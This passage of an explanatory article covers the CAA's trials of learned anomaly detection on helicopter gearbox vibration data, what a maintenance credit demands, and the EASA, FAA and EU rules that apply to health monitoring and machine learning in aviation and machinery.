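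Research on other tail rotor failures supports the AAIB. *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012), a study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), applied machine learning to data from three failures. In two of them, the model could have raised an alert on the flight before the final one, too late for an overnight download. In the third, HUMS had already raised an alert, but the inspection that followed missed the crack. The researchers knew about the failures when they built the models, so new faults may be harder to detect. The CAA concluded that such a system would need to show its results on board after each flight.

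### The CAA's trials of learned anomaly detection

The tail rotor study used a method from an earlier project, which the CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes. In 2002 a warning about metal debris led engineers to a large crack in a Super Puma's bevel pinion, one of the gears in the main gearbox. Such a crack would not normally release metal, and HUMS had raised no alert. Several vibration indicators had been changing, but none was unusual for the fleet.

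GE Aviation developed a system to detect such combinations, and Bristow Helicopters tested it on its Super Pumas. With few confirmed faults to learn from, GE modelled normal behaviour. The model describes the probability density of a set of indicators **x** as a sum of bell-shaped clusters,

*p*(**x**) = Σₖ *w*ₖ N(**x**; **μ**ₖ, **Σ**ₖ),

where *w*ₖ is the weight of cluster *k*, **μ**ₖ its centre and **Σ**ₖ its covariance matrix. Several clusters are useful because healthy gearboxes of the same type can vibrate quite differently. A reading in a region of low density receives a low "fitness score".

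The historical data also contained unknown faults and many readings from broken sensors. GE therefore created more clusters than it needed, measured how well each one represented gearboxes in general and removed the least representative. Engineers would normally choose to remove 1% or 2% of the data's influence, but chose 8% here because sensor problems were common. Removing too little could make the model treat faults as normal, while removing too much could cause false alarms on healthy but unusual gearboxes.

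Most parts had separate models for the level of the indicators and for their change over time. For the models of change, the software subtracted the median of the part's own history from each new reading. In the first trial, the system raised an alert when three of the last four scores were below the threshold.

On the old data from the cracked pinion, the system would have raised an alert about 40 flying hours before engineers removed the gearbox. This is encouraging, but the test was not blind, because that crack was one of the main reasons for the project.

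The first trial ran for six months in 2006 and the second for most of 2008. Among the selected cases from the first trial, the learned system identified six problems that the existing HUMS had missed. Five were faults in the monitoring equipment, and one was a possible gearbox fault. The learned system missed damaged tail rotor bearings that the existing system had caught, perhaps because only one of its eight indicators had changed clearly. GE later added a model that used only two shaft indicators, and this model responded clearly to the same data.

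The second trial's report describes 15 more cases. In one, only the learned system flagged a possible accessory gearbox fault. Both systems responded in nine, and in most of these the learned system's indication was earlier and clearer. One case was a false or premature alert from the learned system, and four remained unexplained. The CAA found no fault that only the existing system had detected.

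| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Existing HUMS, alerts per 100 hours | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Learned system, alerts per 100 hours | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Learned system with a stricter threshold | – | 5.3 |

The stricter threshold would have cut alerts by about 60% while still flagging 14 of the 15 selected cases. The comparison with the existing HUMS in the second trial is less fair, because the figure used doesn't account for a new filter that would have hidden some alerts from operators.

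Nobody established how many of the alerts were real, so these figures are not false alarm rates. Bristow could not obtain any reports on what the repairers found inside the gearboxes it had rejected. The researchers counted an alert as correct if the operator decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings returned to normal afterwards, but replacing a healthy gearbox that vibrated unusually would meet the same criteria. The trials are better evidence that the system found unusual data, including many sensor faults, than that it found damaged gears.

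The system also needed skilled staff. In the second trial, GE's analysts checked the alerts and sent Bristow a daily report, so the results depended on the analysts as well as the model. The software showed how much each indicator had contributed to an alert, but this did not always help. In one case no single indicator stood out, and GE's analysts eventually traced the alert to an unusual relationship between two indicators.

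The CAA judged the system effective and practical and recommended a plan to introduce the technology on helicopters serving UK offshore platforms. By the time the CAA published the report, the manufacturer AgustaWestland had licensed the system for its AW139 helicopters.

### What it takes to replace an inspection

In the CAA trials, the learned system supplemented the existing checks. A maintenance credit goes further by letting an operator replace or reduce a scheduled task based on the monitoring. This can reduce safety, even if the same monitoring improves safety when added to the existing checks. Suppose a scheduled inspection finds 90% of faults and a monitoring system independently finds 80%. Together they miss 2%. If the operator drops the inspection, the system alone misses 20%, twice as many as the inspection alone would.

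The main US guidance is section MG 15 of the Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 29-2C. It covers everything from the sensor to the maintenance action, and an applicant must address three matters.

**Criticality.** The applicant works out what could happen if the system failed to give a warning, which depends on what other protection remains. In EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2010-12* (2012), the FAA objected to treating failures of certain monitoring systems as minor, and argued that the classification should depend on how heavily the operator relies on the system. EASA accepted the comment and explained why it had chosen Level D, the second-lowest of aviation's five software levels. A low level is easier to justify while the scheduled inspection continues.

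To validate a monitoring system, the applicant has to explain how the fault changes the readings and show that the system detects it. Direct evidence includes seeded-fault tests and examinations of parts removed from service. The US Army's target of 90% detection with 90% confidence, for example, required the system to detect 22 faulty bearings without a miss. Without examinations of removed parts, the CAA trials could not support a claim of this kind.

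In a **controlled introduction to service**, the operator runs the system alongside the existing inspections and compares the results before dropping any inspections. The CAA recommended a similar step for the learned system. It also asked manufacturers and repairers to record the condition of the gearboxes they dismantle, because without those records a trial could run for years and still not establish the detection rate.

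### Certification rules for helicopters and aeroplanes

EASA's design rule for vibration monitoring on large helicopters is CS 29.1465. It sets minimum standards for systems that manufacturers submit for certification, but does not require anyone to install one. According to EASA's 2012 document, paragraph (a) applies to every such system, including one that monitors only a few parts. Under paragraph (b), a system that an operator needs in order to comply with an operating rule must also cover all the usual monitoring functions, unless the applicant can show that another reliable method covers the missing ones.

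The European operating rule, SPA.HOFO.155, has required vibration monitoring since January 2019 on many helicopters that carry passengers or cargo offshore in hostile environments, including older ones with more than nine passenger seats. The operator must also have a system for collecting the data, judging the condition of parts and responding to developing faults. LN-OPG and G-WNSR had monitoring equipment on board, but it did not protect their crews because of failures in these tasks. Aerossurance quotes a note in the accompanying guidance that a system used for maintenance credit may need a higher level of integrity.

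CS 29.1465 doesn't specify an algorithm. EASA considered detailed technical requirements inappropriate because the systems varied so much and were still developing. A manufacturer can therefore propose a learned model, but still has to show that it works. The December 2024 revision, part of Amendment 12 to the helicopter specifications, gives more guidance on using vibration monitoring to support airworthiness decisions.

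When EASA consulted on its proposal between October 2010 and January 2011, the FAA saw no need to adopt a matching rule and warned that EASA's approach would confuse applicants seeking maintenance credit. EASA replied that guidance alone could not ensure a minimum standard for equipment that operating rules required. It kept MG 15 as an acceptable means of compliance.

In *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*, Meissner, Pohya and colleagues (2025) review what an operator would need in order to replace scheduled maintenance tasks with automated monitoring. They find guidelines for helicopters but no equivalent for large aeroplanes, although an aviation authority must approve any use of monitoring to determine airworthiness. Most current applications therefore involve non-critical systems, or help airlines avoid unexpected breakdowns without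 replacing an inspection.

Meissner and colleagues, who work for the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Airbus and Delta Air Lines, point out in their review that most scheduled tasks lead to no repair. That is a reason to look for cheaper methods, but such tasks can still be worthwhile, as inspection was in the earlier pump example even when the chance of finding a fault was only just above 1%. They also note that operators must be able to opt out of automated monitoring, so manufacturers still need to provide a conventional maintenance schedule.

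### Rules for machine learning

Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program to a written requirement. They cannot do this for the individual weights of a neural network, so EASA has been developing additional guidance. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, which would include a model that advises a maintenance engineer. Applicants should provide evidence about the training data, the model's performance on new data and its behaviour outside its intended conditions, and should assess security threats specific to machine learning.

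The concept paper is not binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI, as a first step towards rules for particular areas of aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, began work in 2019 on a joint process for developing learned components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The drafts concentrated on models that stop learning before they enter service. GE's anomaly models can be updated as new flight data arrive, which would make approval harder because the model in use could differ from the one engineers tested.

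The EU's AI Act (2024) places its main technical requirements on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. A safety component performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. Software that only suggests when to order a pump bearing would usually not be high-risk, while a model that stops the pump to protect workers could be. Monitoring can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and the Act gives water-pressure monitoring as an example.

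The Act's requirements were originally to apply from August 2026 for infrastructure and from August 2027 for product safety components. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. For certified aircraft equipment, the requirements take effect separately, through aviation rules.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers factory equipment such as pumps. It requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A model that keeps learning while it controls an emergency stop would clearly need this assessment, but whether a model frozen before sale would need it is less clear. Advisory maintenance software without a safety function is not on the list of products that require the assessment.

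Of these rules, the AI Act deals most directly with the attacks described earlier. It requires high-risk systems to have measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate, but doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum test score. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the risks justify it. For helicopters, a separate EASA rule, CS 29.1319, covers protection against deliberate electronic interference, but a general security assessment need not include attacks designed for a particular machine-learning model.

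Ordinary advisory software may therefore reach a factory without being tested on manipulated readings. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will partly address this when its main requirements take effect in December 2027. It covers most software that connects to a device or network, and requires makers to protect data from unauthorised changes. That should make it harder to alter a pump's readings on their way to the model, but the maker would still not have to show how the model responds if someone does alter them.
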